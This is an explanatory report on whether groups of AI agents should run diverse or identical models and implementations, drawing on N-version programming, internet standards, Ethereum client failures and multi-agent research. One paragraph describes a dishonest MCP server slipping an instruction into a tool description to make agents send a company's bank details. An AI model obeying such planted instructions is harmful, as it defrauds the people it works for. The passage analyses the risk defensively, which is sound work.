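Different implementations do, however, have an advantage in exposing gaps in a specification. In the reactor project, every fault that remained when the teams compared their finished programs came from something the requirements had left out or left unclear. Five of these faults appeared in only one program, because the teams had filled the gaps differently, and two appeared in two programs. Three copies of one program would have filled each gap in the same way, so comparing them would not have revealed these faults.

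The method works best when the specification allows only one answer to each test. The C standard leaves the results of many operations open, so Yang and colleagues had to design their generator to avoid those operations, because correct compilers could disagree on them. Invoices have no such standard. Early on, many of the differences between the buying group's agents would probably come from questions the companies had never settled, such as whether a discount applies before or after tax. A clerk would have to decide each question, but the group could then add the decision to its definitions so that the same disagreement need not come up again.

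## Can one standard safely join many implementations?

The buying group could have both interoperability and diversity if it agreed on an interface, meaning the messages that systems exchange and what those messages mean, and let each member choose its own implementation. All five agents would send invoices in one format, with "amount due" defined as including tax, but each company would run its own model.

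How well this works depends on how precise the interface is and how different the implementations behind it really are.

### The internet's two-implementation rule

The internet joins independent implementations through shared standards on a huge scale. A browser can load a page from a server with which it shares no code, because both follow the same published protocols. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of these protocols and, under its rules, has long asked for evidence that independent teams can implement them.

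Under the IETF's 1996 rules, a specification started as a Proposed Standard. To reach the next level, it needed a report showing that at least two implementations from different code bases worked together. Widespread use could then make it a full Standard. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) merged the top two levels. A specification can now become an Internet Standard if at least two independent implementations work together, are widely used and have run successfully, and if it has no unused features that make it much harder to implement. The IETF dropped the formal report because it considers widespread use enough proof that implementations work together. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft that would replace the earlier rules, keeps the two-implementation requirement.

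The rule mainly tests the specification. As in the reactor project, teams that work separately from one text may fill its gaps differently, and those differences reveal the gaps.

But most specifications never have to meet this test. Housley and colleagues found that the vast majority stayed at the first level, where the IETF usually requires no implementation, according to Salz and Bradner. The rule also doesn't limit how many users may depend on one implementation. A protocol could qualify with two independent programs even if nine in ten users ran the same one, and a flaw in that program would affect most users.

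### Four operating systems behind one file server

In *BASE* (2001), Rodrigues, Castro and Liskov measured the overhead of putting different existing products behind one interface. They built a file server from four computers that each held a full copy of the files and ran a different operating system: Linux, Solaris, OpenBSD or FreeBSD. The computers voted on the result of every request. With four copies, the service stays correct even if a bug or an attack makes one behave arbitrarily. They called this opportunistic N-version programming because competing suppliers had already written and tested the versions for their own customers.

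All four systems supported NFS, a standard protocol for using files on another computer, but NFS left too many details open for a vote to work by comparing their replies. When a user opens a file, the server returns a label called a file handle for use in later requests. NFS lets each server choose its own labels, so four correct servers return four different labels for one file. They may also list a folder's files in different orders and record slightly different times for the same change.

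Rodrigues and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter specification on top of NFS. It describes the server's contents as a numbered list of files, folders and links, which they call the abstract state. A file's label comes from its place in the list, and the entries in each folder are always in alphabetical order. To timestamp a change, one computer proposes a time, and the others check that it is close to their own clocks and later than the last one proposed.

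A small program called a conformance wrapper sits in front of each server. When a request arrives with a common label, the wrapper looks up the server's own label, passes the request on and translates the reply. Other functions convert a server's contents to the abstract state and back, so the servers can repair one another. Each server restarts on a schedule, compares its contents with the others' in abstract form and fetches correct copies of anything damaged or out of date. A Linux server can recover a file from the Solaris and OpenBSD copies, although the three store files differently on disk.

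Rodrigues and colleagues also applied the method to Thor, a database. All four copies of Thor ran the same program, which can give different results because it does several things at once in no fixed order.

| | File server | Database |
|---|---|---|
| New code, in statements | 1,105 | 658 |
| Existing code, in statements | 17,735 | 37,055 |
| Extra running time with four copies of one system | 26–28% | 29–45% |

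The figure for existing file-server code covers only the parts of Linux that handle files, NFS and the disk. Most of the file server's extra running time came from the voting protocol, and Rodrigues and colleagues estimate that translation accounted for 8 to 11 percentage points. Translation therefore required about a thousand statements of new code and added about a tenth to the running time, which is modest for a service that can outvote and repair a faulty member.

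A test that took 338 seconds on Linux alone took 1,662 seconds on a group of computers running four different operating systems, 391 per cent longer. The group was only 4 per cent slower than OpenBSD, the slowest of the four, which took 1,599 seconds. Because the group needed agreement from just three computers, it might have come close to Solaris, the third fastest at 1,009 seconds, but it took 65 per cent longer, partly because OpenBSD kept falling behind and asking the others for updates.

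Much of the Linux server's speed came from breaking the NFS standard, which requires a server to store a change safely before confirming it. Linux confirmed changes before they were safely stored. Someone who used only Linux would have had a server that could lose recent work in a crash. The case also shows that products that claim to support a standard can differ even where the standard is explicit.

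The file server was a favourable case, because NFS had already made the four products similar. Rodrigues and colleagues warn that products with very different behaviour need complicated wrappers, which are likely to contain bugs. Some products also give no access to information that a wrapper needs. Thor's public interface, for example, did not provide all the data that had to be converted. Rodrigues and colleagues had the source code, so they used internal functions instead. A company that rents a language model over the internet could not do that.

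"BASE: Using Abstraction to Improve Fault Tolerance" measured the method's overhead but not whether the four operating systems really failed separately. It assumed that competition would keep products from different suppliers independent, the kind of assumption that Knight and Leveson's experiment had already called into question. The same wrapper and conversion functions also worked for all four file servers, so an error in those 1,105 shared statements could affect all four at once. That risk is still worth taking, because the shared code is far smaller than an operating system and easier to check.

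A vote among the copies also can't correct a false request. If a compromised agent entered a false account number in the buying group's register of suppliers, all four servers would store it.

### Ethereum's clients

Ethereum, a public network for digital payments and programs, is a live test on a larger scale. Its participants keep identical copies of a record and can add a block of transactions to it every 12 seconds. Participants called validators deposit the network's currency, ether (ETH), as security, and propose and vote on blocks. Each validator uses two programs, a consensus client that handles the voting and an execution client that computes the results of transactions. Several teams write each kind of client independently, and all the clients have to compute exactly the same results, or their users will end up with different records.

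The software treats a block as final once validators with two thirds of the deposits have voted for it. The harm a faulty client can do therefore depends on how many validators use it.

| Share of validators using the faulty client | If the client stops working | If the client accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one third | The others still finalise blocks | The others reject the block and carry on |
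| Between one and two thirds | Finality stops | Neither side can finalise its chain |
| More than two thirds | Finality stops | The faulty clients can finalise the invalid chain |

The last outcome is the worst, because people would have to decide outside the software which chain to keep. If finality only stops, the network can recover once operators repair the client. The limits are a little tighter than the table shows, because some validators are always offline. If 97 per cent normally vote, losing a client with a 31 per cent share leaves fewer than two thirds voting.

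### Old votes that overloaded two clients

Ethereum lost finality twice in May 2023. *Mainnet postmortems* (2025) by Offchain Labs, which develops the consensus client Prysm, traces both failures to votes for old blocks. Some clients, including Lighthouse, send such votes when their execution client stops responding. The votes were valid, but Prysm had to recompute earlier states of the record to check them, and so many arrived that it ran out of computing power. Teku, a client from another team, also had trouble with them.

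Lighthouse kept working because it discarded the old votes. Prysm's developers had Prysm process them so that it could find the right chain if the network ever split into many branches. They concluded that Lighthouse's choice was better on those two days because the network had not split, but that discarding votes could have made a real split worse. The specification allowed two reasonable policies, and having both in use helped the network recover.

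The failures in May 2023 also show how separately written clients can fail together. Prysm had about a third of the network, but participation in the vote fell to 31 per cent on the second day, far below what losing Prysm alone would explain. Missing blocks also lowered the figure, because validators' votes have to go into blocks. Prysm and Teku could fail together without a common bug in their code because both used a computationally heavy way of checking the same kind of message, which another client sent while following the rules.

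Prysm failed again on 4 December 2025, the day after an upgrade called Fusaka, but this time the other clients kept working. The cause was similar. Votes from computers that had fallen behind made Prysm recompute earlier versions of the record, in some cases more than 700 times at once.

| | 11 May 2023 | 12 May 2023 | 4 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest participation in the vote | 40% | 31% | 75% |
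| Blocks missed | about 47 | about 149 | 248 |
| Delay in finality | 4 epochs (26 minutes) | 9 epochs (58 minutes) | none |

According to *Post Fusaka issues summary*, the share of Ethereum validators voting fell from about 97 to 77 per cent in December, and the drop roughly matched the Prysm client's share of the network. If Prysm's share had been 35 per cent, participation would have fallen to about 62 per cent, below the two-thirds needed for finality. This is good evidence that a mix of clients contained the fault, because the clients and the threshold are known and the arithmetic is simple.

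Diversity protected the network's users more than it protected Prysm's own users. Validators lost about 382 ETH in rewards in December, compared with roughly 83 ETH in penalties and missed revenue over both days in 2023. The December problems lasted four and a half hours, even though Prysm already had a setting that avoided the fault. Its developers announced the setting at 4:34 in the morning, and participation was back above 80 per cent eleven minutes later.

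The December incident may also have made the network less diverse. Offchain Labs reported that, as a consequence of the incident, Lighthouse might have had more than 56 per cent of the network by 12 December, a share it called dangerously close to the two-thirds threshold. That share was already far above one third, and if Lighthouse had failed as Prysm did, only about 41 per cent of validators would have kept voting. It is sensible for each operator to move to the client that has just proved reliable, but doing so makes the next failure more dangerous for everyone.

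### What several clients cost

Every client team has to implement each change to Ethereum's specification, and each team can make its own mistakes. *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective* covers six consensus clients and five execution clients over the 15 months to December 2025. It lists 39 important faults, with at least one in every client. Having only one client of each type would have required less work and might have led to far fewer faults, but each of those faults would have affected everybody.

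Some of the faults made clients disagree about what was valid. Prysm's check of one kind of cryptographic proof gave different results from the other clients', and the execution client Erigon calculated a wrong result for a valid block. Others slowed or crashed a client. At least four of the six consensus clients had trouble with "data columns", a new way of dividing up data introduced in Fusaka. Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict this clustering, since a difficult part of the job is difficult for every team. But the list doesn't show whether the four clients failed on the same inputs, and the descriptions suggest different problems, such as a crash in one and slow processing in another.

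Testing also gets harder, because six consensus clients and five execution clients can form 30 pairs, and a fault may appear in only one of them. After Fusaka, the execution client Nethermind rejected a valid block while running with the consensus client Nimbus. The fault affected few users and was hard to reproduce because it involved a copy of Nethermind compiled in an unusual way.

Shared test networks help, but when they fail to expose a fault, every team that relies on them can miss it. The code behind Prysm's December failure had run on test networks for a month without trouble because the conditions that triggered the failure never occurred there. In 2023 the main test network had 457,000 validators and the real network had more than 560,000, and this larger size partly explains why Prysm became overloaded. Offchain Labs has since suggested adding misbehaving computers to test networks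 of realistic size, which would make testing more expensive for all the teams.

Ethereum's experience applies only partly to agents. Its specification determines one right result for each block, so if a client produces a different result, either the client is faulty or the specification has a gap. The buying group could have equally strict rules for formatting messages and adding tax. But no specification can settle how an agent should read every badly printed credit note, and the group wants its models to differ in those readings.

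### Flaws in the standard itself

A standard protects its users from bugs in one another's implementations, but not from flaws in the standard itself. Birman and Schneider warned the US Air Force in 2008 that standards are a form of monoculture. A successful standard is widely used, so attackers have good reason to study it. Randomly changing each copy of a program does not protect against a flaw in what the program or its interface is supposed to do.

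Birman and Schneider's example was e-mail that people read in a browser. The web standards behind it allowed a message to run programs, download more code and open files. Each feature had a sensible purpose, such as displaying attachments, but together they turned e-mail into something close to an operating system. Because the standards worked on every kind of computer, Birman and Schneider thought the long-term threat could be even greater than the one from the widespread use of Windows, though they had no measurements to support this. They still considered it foolish to abandon the standards and advised the Air Force to adopt them cautiously, especially any that let a computer download code.

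Tool descriptions in agent protocols resemble downloaded code, because an agent's model reads them from an MCP server to decide what to do. A dishonest server could add an instruction to a description, such as a request to include the company's bank details with every order. The description would still be valid text in the right field, so a correct implementation of the protocol would pass it on. Different models might respond differently, which gives a mixed group some protection, but all of them are exposed to the instruction. A mixed group has no protection if the format cannot express something, as with the schema that had no field for credit notes.

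### The library behind the standard

Many developers use a library, ready-made code that handles a standard's messages, instead of implementing the standard themselves. A shared library can bring back the monoculture that separate implementations were meant to avoid. The buying group could have five models from five laboratories and still use the same MCP software kit to read every message, so a fault in the kit would affect all five agents before any model received the invoice.

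Flashbots' *BuilderNet Incident Report* (2025) describes a fault in reused code. BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks for Ethereum's validators, relied on code from Reth, one of Ethereum's execution clients. When the network changed some of its limits on 9 December 2025, BuilderNet's copy of the Reth code lacked the needed update, so BuilderNet put a wrong value in its blocks. The rest of the network rejected them, and BuilderNet added only three blocks in about 55 minutes.

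The fault did not spread beyond BuilderNet because other participants checked its blocks using code that had the update. If more than two thirds of the validators had run clients that relied on the same outdated copy, they would have agreed with BuilderNet's wrong value and could have finalised its blocks. A company assessing how diverse its agents are should therefore check their libraries as well as their models.

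Using two libraries creates a different problem, because they may interpret the same message differently. Suppose an invoice contains the field "amount due" twice, first with 100 dollars and then with 10,000, and the group's schema doesn't forbid this. The agent that checks invoices has a library that uses the first value, so it approves a bill for 100 dollars. The agent that pays them has a library that uses the last value, so it pays 10,000. Both libraries work as their developers intended, but a dishonest supplier who knows that they differ can exploit the difference. If both agents used the same library, they would at least agree on the amount.

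The obvious remedy is to require every agent to reject an invoice with a repeated field. Internet engineers have argued for decades about whether programs should be that strict.

### How tolerance lets a protocol decay

The early internet followed the robustness principle: "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept." An early version came with an admission that people might interpret the specification differently. A tolerant receiver could still use a message that was slightly wrong, so the network could grow before anyone had perfected the specification.

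Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, argue that this tolerance does damage over time. When receivers accept an error, the sender's developers never learn about it. The faulty program spreads, and anyone who writes a new receiver has to make it accept the error too. Eventually the error becomes part of the protocol in practice, although it isn't in the specification. Engineers call the result bug-for-bug compatibility.

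In TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, a browser opens a connection with a message that can end in a series of optional items, and the specification allows them in any order. Some widely used servers broke the connection if the last item was empty. The browsers were following the rules, but their developers had to arrange the items so that the last one was never empty, and everyone who wrote a new browser had to know about the servers' fault.

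Thomson and Schinazi describe two situations that tend to persist. If most existing programs are strict, a faulty new program fails at once and its developers fix it. If most are tolerant, the faulty program works, and later programs must tolerate its faults too. Thomson and Schinazi base this on observing widely used protocols and give no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible and the TLS case fits it. Ethereum is clearly in the strict situation. BuilderNet's monitoring raised an alert two minutes after the limits changed, because the network refused BuilderNet's blocks.

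They recommend continually correcting both the specification and the programs. When developers find an input that the specification doesn't cover, they should report it and agree on a rule instead of each inventing a workaround. Programs should return clear error messages that reach someone who can fix the fault. The rule doesn't have to be severe as long as it is exact. The protocol that internet providers use to exchange routes originally required a router to reset the connection if it received a malformed update, but many routers dropped only the affected route. In 2015 the IETF standardized this milder practice with precise rules so that every router could handle the same error in the same way.

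Language models make the old problem more pressing. Thomson and Schinazi mention that some people interpret the robustness principle to mean that a receiver should act on what the sender probably intended, and language models are very good at guessing that. Suppose one supplier's software always leaves the minus sign off its credit notes, and four of the group's agents learn to recognise the credit notes from their wording. The payments are right, so nobody tells the supplier. If a sixth company then joins with an agent that follows the schema exactly, that agent will pay each of these credit notes as a bill, and the company will have to copy the others' undocumented workaround to join the group.

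The workaround is also less stable here than in ordinary software. The servers that rejected an empty last item did so every time, so browser developers could plan for it. A model's guess can change when the supplier updates the model, and five models may produce five different guesses. Tolerance would therefore slowly replace the group's agreed format with an unwritten one that depends on which models its members run.

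Strictness can also cause problems. If an agent rejects every faulty message, some payments will be late, and a small supplier that can't change its software may lose its customers. Thomson and Schinazi accept temporary workarounds for systems that are hard to update, and warn that excluding too many participants can split a protocol into incompatible versions. The Internet Architecture Board published their document with broad but not unanimous approval, because some engineers doubted that the advice applied in every situation. Requiring regular maintenance also doesn't ensure that it happens. The IETF's 1996 rules called for yearly reviews of specifications that had not reached the top level, but Housley and colleagues dropped the requirement in 2011 because the reviews had not taken place and nobody had noticed any harm.

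The group could use its models to guess what a faulty document means without making payments based on those guesses. For example, an agent that receives a credit note without a minus sign could hold the payment and tell the supplier which field looks wrong and what it should probably contain. If a supplier can't correct its software, the companies could add the exception to their common definitions, where a new member would find it.

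## Do teams of different models outperform teams of one model?

A common format lets the buying group run different models, but the group might still do better with one, depending on what the agents need from each other. Agents that check each other's reading of a document should make different mistakes. Agents that act without consulting each other may need to make the same choice, or they may need to make different ones, as when they book delivery slots at the same warehouse. Agents that suggest ways to cut the electricity bill are most useful if their suggestions vary.

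### Six answers from one model, or one from each of six

In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined models in layers. In a two-layer version, several "proposer" models answer a request, and an "aggregator" model reads their answers and writes a final one. A team of freely available models scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5 per cent for GPT-4 Omni. The score measures how often a judge based on GPT-4 prefers a system's answers to GPT-4's own.

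A team may beat a single model just by making more attempts, even if its members are all the same model. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, therefore compared two teams that each produced six answers. One took an answer from each of six models, and the other took all six from the best of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B. With the same aggregator, the mixed team scored 59.1 per cent and the team using only WizardLM's answers scored 65.7 per cent. WizardLM alone scored 53.1 per cent, and the six models averaged 37.3 per cent.

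Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-MAS*, got the opposite result by giving models different jobs. They tested 27 models on answering questions, revising answers, combining answers, planning and evaluating. Then, in four team designs, they gave each role to the candidate model with the best record at that job in that subject. In all four designs, the mixed team's average score was 2.3 to 5.7 percentage points higher than the best single-model team's.

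| | Li and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six general models of very unequal quality | Qwen2.5-32B, its coding and maths relatives, and Mistral Small |
| Tasks | Everyday instructions | Maths, coding, science, medicine and finance |
| Jobs | The same for every proposer | Different for each role |
| One-model team | 65.7% | 60.1–64.3% |
| Mixed team | 59.1% | 65.9–67.3% |
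| Computing | Six answers and one synthesis for each team | The same team design, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters |

These results are compatible, because both favour using the best available model for each job. When every proposer has the same job, replacing the best model's answers with weaker ones lowers the quality of the proposals. Li and colleagues also tested three small models, one best at general knowledge, one at code and one at mathematics. In each subject, six answers from the right specialist beat all 13 mixtures they tried. A mixture won only when the questions came from all three subjects and the team did not know which subject each question belonged to. Even then, only two of the 13 beat six answers from the best all-round model, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

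Three of the four models in the main test by Ye and colleagues belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so much of the gain probably came from specialisation within a family. Choosing the right model for each role also mattered. Of five teams with models assigned to roles arbitrarily, three did slightly better than a single-model team on a set of maths problems, one did slightly worse, and one got only 24.8 per cent of the problems right.

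The largest gains came from combining an ordinary chat model with a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps. In one design, a team of chat models solved 23 per cent of a set of competition maths problems, a team of reasoning models solved none, and a mixed team solved 70 per cent. The same reasoning model solved 40 per cent in another design, so it probably had trouble with the first team's procedures, not with the mathematics. Mixing helped by keeping the reasoning model out of roles it couldn't perform.

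### When a weaker member helps

Mixing models reduces the mistakes that team members share, but it often adds members that make more mistakes of their own. Suppose model A misreads 10 per cent of the buying group's documents, and three copies of A all misread the same 8 per cent but make their other mistakes independently. Replacing two of the copies with models B and C would reduce the share of documents that all three agents misread to 4 per cent.

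| Team | Errors of each member | Misread by all | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of A | 10%, 10%, 10% | 8% | 8.1% |
| A with equally good B and C | 10%, 10%, 10% | 4% | 5.1% |
| A with weaker B and C | 10%, 25%, 25% | 4% | 10.6% |

With the weaker models, the vote is worse than A alone. In this example, adding B and C improves on A only if their error rate is below about 19.5 per cent, which is nearly twice A's.

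Li and colleagues found that adding a second model could raise or lower accuracy on general-knowledge questions. They combined 30 answers from Qwen2-7B, then added answers from another model. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which was about as accurate as Qwen, raised accuracy by around 2 per cent. Adding a coding model that was 5 points less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5 per cent.

The paper also analysed about 70 combinations of models and settings on each of three tests. A one-standard-deviation increase in the proposers' average accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points in the team's score, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for a one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of their answers.

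Some of the teams that Li and colleagues treat as single-model teams contained two models. For example, a Qwen model combined the answers that WizardLM wrote. On general knowledge, where Qwen2-7B always combined the answers, teams scored 71.3 per cent with six answers from Llama, 70.7 per cent with three each from Llama and Qwen, and 69.0 per cent with six from Qwen. The all-Qwen team was the only one that used a single model throughout, and it scored lowest. On code and mathematics, though, teams did better when the specialist that wrote the answers also combined them.

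These models are all old now, but Nogueira and colleagues also found in their more recent coding study that the best single model was slightly more reliable than the best pairing.

### Making the same choice without talking

Similarity is an advantage when agents have to make the same choice and can't communicate. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. One version accepted any valid answer. The others promised a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer or for giving a different one. The reward was real only for the people, who could win a dollar.

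| How often two partners gave the same answer | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer would do | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for the same answer | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for different answers | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Models' choices were more alike than people's, even when the models had no reason to match. Both models and people changed their choices when matching was rewarded. The models chose the number 1 in 5.8 per cent of responses when they could give any positive number, and in 78.8 per cent when they were rewarded for matching. Copies of one model were better than different models at settling on the same answer.

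When the aim was to give different answers, copies of the same model did much worse than people, and different models came closer to the human result. An agent that picks at random from *n* answers matches its partner on average once in *n* tries, whatever the partner does. That is about 8 per cent of the time for months and far less for cities. Some models hardly adjusted. Copies of Gemma 3 still matched 93 per cent of the time when only different answers were rewarded, compared with 11 per cent for copies of DeepSeek-R1.

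Asking a model to list many answers and pick one at random made copies of it less likely to give the same answer. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, had the same effect, but it also made copies worse at matching when that was the goal.

An organised group can usually get its agents to make different choices more easily than by using different models. If five agents need different delivery slots, the group can number the agents and have agent 3 take the third slot. Identical copies would then do as well as different models. Similarity is a bigger problem when nobody has planned for the agents to affect each other. For example, the agents of five unconnected companies might all schedule their heaviest electricity use for the same cheap hour and overload the local supply.

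### Cooperating with a similar agent

Similarity may also help agents cooperate when their interests conflict. Suppose two companies' agents deal with each other once, and each can warn the other about a dishonest supplier. Sending a warning costs the sender $1 and saves the receiver $3. If both send one, each company gains $2. But each company does better by sending nothing, whatever the other does, so two self-interested agents would both stay silent and gain nothing. This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

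In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues studied a possible solution called similarity-based cooperation. Before acting, each agent sees a number that measures how differently the two agents behave. Suppose both follow the rule "send the warning if the difference is close to zero". They behave identically, so both send a warning. If one company switches to an agent that never sends warnings, the difference rises and the other agent stays silent too. The company that switched then gains nothing instead of 2 dollars.

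The measurement doesn't have to be perfect. If it detects the switch with probability *q*, the company that switched gains 3 × (1 − *q*) dollars on average, so switching doesn't pay as long as *q* is at least one third.

This kind of cooperation requires a similarity measure that reflects how the agents would act in this situation. Running the same model isn't enough, because one line in a prompt could tell a copy to stay silent. Both agents must also be able to trust the measure, and neither company can change its agent after the measurement. Even then, similarity doesn't ensure cooperation, because an outcome in which neither agent ever sends warnings is also stable. Two different models could cooperate in the same way if both followed the rule.

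It is unclear whether language models would use such information well. In a guessing game, Ballestero and colleagues told some models that their partner was an identical copy. This changed the models' written reasoning considerably but had little effect on their choices on average, though the result might differ in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation can also harm outsiders. If the two agents worked for competing suppliers, the same rule could help them keep prices high.

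### More kinds of ideas

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss topics in AI research and write a proposal after each discussion. They measured the variety of the proposals with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. Fifty nearly identical proposals would score a little above 1.

Their best test of mixing models included 50 discussions on each of 20 topics, held by groups of three agents playing first-year PhD students. When all three agents ran DeepSeek-V3, the 50 proposals on a topic scored 2.75 on average. When one ran DeepSeek-V3, one GPT-4o and one Claude Sonnet 4, the average was 3.40, and variety rose on 19 of the 20 topics.

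A smaller test seems to contradict this. Mixing models raised variety by 34 per cent in groups of senior experts from different fields, but did not raise it for the students. Chen and colleagues conclude that mixing helps mainly where authority suppresses disagreement. But they used only five topics with 25 discussions each in the smaller test, and compared it with single-model results from 20 topics with 50 discussions each. Fewer proposals leave less room for distinct ideas, so the larger test is more reliable.

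Adding more copies of one model had a smaller effect. In a separate set of discussions, going from three agents to seven raised the score only from 3.09 to 3.32. These scores don't measure the quality of the additional ideas.

### Does discussion make different models agree?

Differences between models are useful only if they persist as the agents talk to each other. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents review code, résumés and scientific papers over five rounds. In most set-ups, the variance of the agents' scores fell by about half or more, and the average score changed less with each round.

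Agents sometimes agree for good reason. In the code experiment, one agent rewrote the program after each round of comments, so the reviewers may have agreed more because the code had improved. The overall rate of security flaws fell by up to half. But among programs that the reviewers considered ready to use, some kinds of flaw became more common over the rounds.

The résumé experiment is clearer evidence of harm. Ganesh and colleagues instructed one of four evaluators to favour stereotypical candidates for two rounds. The other evaluators' scores became biased and stayed biased after the instruction ended. The bias spread even when each evaluator ran a different model.

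Ganesh and colleagues conclude that mixing models does not reduce these risks, but two of their three experiments hardly test this. In the mixed versions of the code and paper experiments, different roles, such as author and reviewer, used different models, but all the reviewers on a panel used the same one. Their growing agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether different models converge. Only the résumé experiment put different models on the same panel.

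A team's performance seems to depend on what its agents show each other. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents, 100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6, separately analyse ten years of stock-market data. The agents disagreed mainly because they chose different methods. For example, their estimates of how fast trading volume had grown depended almost entirely on whether they counted dollars or shares. Much of the disagreement was between the two models, which preferred different measures.

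The agents then revised their work after reading criticism from other AI reviewers, but their estimates stayed almost as far apart. When they read the five highest-rated reports, most of the disagreement disappeared, largely because they copied the methods in those reports. Exchanging criticism may therefore preserve more independent judgement than exchanging finished answers, but it may also correct few mistakes if it changes few answers.

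An obvious safeguard is to have each agent write down its ideas before seeing anyone else's. Chen and colleagues tested this and found that discussions started with more varied ideas but did not necessarily end with more varied proposals. In a controlled comparison with agents playing senior researchers, the final proposals were less varied with the procedure on all 20 topics, scoring 2.67 compared with 3.13 without it. With agents playing students, the procedure made no significant difference.

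These results conflict with the paper's conclusion that writing separately first consistently increases diversity. This may be partly because the procedure also changed who spoke in each round. The group also still had to turn its separate ideas into one proposal, which removed any variety within the group.

Answering first therefore protects diversity only if someone keeps the first answers. The buying group could record each agent's reading of a document before it sees the others' readings, and base the vote on those first readings. In the earlier example with equally good models, the vote would be wrong on 5.1 per cent of documents. If B and C read A's answer first and adopted it, the vote would be wrong on 10 per cent, the same as A alone. The agents could still discuss the documents on which their first readings differed. For ideas about the electricity bill, the group could keep every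 agent's original list and let a manager choose from all of them.

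## How much diversity is worth its cost, and who pays for it?

A mixed team costs more than a uniform one because somebody has to connect its members, test them and keep them up to date. Whether the extra expense is worthwhile depends on how much damage each additional implementation prevents.

### One decision in numbers

Suppose the buying group must send a large batch of payments by a deadline each year, and missing it would cost 1,000,000 dollars. Each implementation of the payment agent has a 5 per cent chance of failing on the day, but one working implementation can send the whole batch. As in the beta-factor model, a tenth of each implementation's failures come from causes that stop every implementation, and the rest are independent. Each pair of implementations also needs a translator so that one can take over from the other.

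Common causes then stop every implementation 0.5 per cent of the time. The remaining 4.5 per cent of failures are independent, so they stop all *n* implementations with probability 0.045ⁿ. If each translator costs *c* dollars a year, the expected yearly cost is approximately

1,000,000 × (0.005 + 0.045ⁿ) + *c* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

| Implementations | Expected loss | Translators | Total at $500 per translator | Total at $2,000 per translator |
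|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $7,025 | 1 | $7,525 | $9,025 |
| 3 | $5,091 | 3 | $6,591 | $11,091 |
| 4 | $5,004 | 6 | $8,004 | $17,004 |

Three implementations are best at the lower translator price and two at the higher one. The second implementation reduces the expected loss by almost $43,000. The third reduces it by only another $1,934 and needs two more translators, so it is worth adding only if each translator costs less than about $967.

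The expected loss stays above 5,000 dollars however many implementations the group adds, because the common causes still stop all of them. A group with two implementations would save 2,500 dollars a year by removing half of those causes, but only 934 dollars by adding a third implementation at the lower price.

Removing common causes can be expensive too. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied whether one set of training data can produce several models that don't fail together. It can if the failures come from random choices made during training, because training again on the same data may give a different result. But if the data lack the necessary examples, the group has to pay for more data. Suppose one document in 1,000 is of a rare kind. A random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of that kind, and every model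 trained on such a sample may misread documents of that kind. With 3,000 documents the chance falls to 5 per cent, and with 5,000 to 0.7 per cent.

The calculation leaves out the cost of buying, running and testing each implementation. It also assumes that translators make no mistakes and that everyone can see when an implementation has failed. A missed payment run is easy to notice, but an agent that misreads a credit note appears to be working. The common share is also hard to know in advance. If it were 40 per cent instead of 10, the expected cost would be 21,400 dollars with two implementations and 21,527 with three, so two would be best even at the lower price.

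Even when the group would gain from a second implementation, every company may be unwilling to buy it alone. Suppose the five companies would split the loss from a missed deadline equally, and a second implementation costs 20,000 dollars a year, including its translator. It reduces the group's expected loss by almost 43,000 dollars, of which each company's share is about 8,600. A company that paid the full cost would therefore lose money, but all five would gain if they paid 4,000 dollars each.

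### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

A company's choice of model can also affect its competitors. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analysed two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, but it gives both the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

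Take three candidates who would be worth 200,000 dollars, 100,000 dollars and nothing to either firm. Each firm's staff put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. In one standard model of ranking errors, a firm's average gain is then:

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | $124,100 | $122,900 |
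| Firm uses the algorithm | $127,700 | $123,600 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets $123,600, which is $500 less than if both relied on their staff.

This happens because a firm that hires second and uses the same algorithm has to take the algorithm's second choice, while with its own ranking it would often get its first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the paradox can occur whenever two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, either ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The other is that a firm hiring second does better if its rival's ranking is less accurate, since the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

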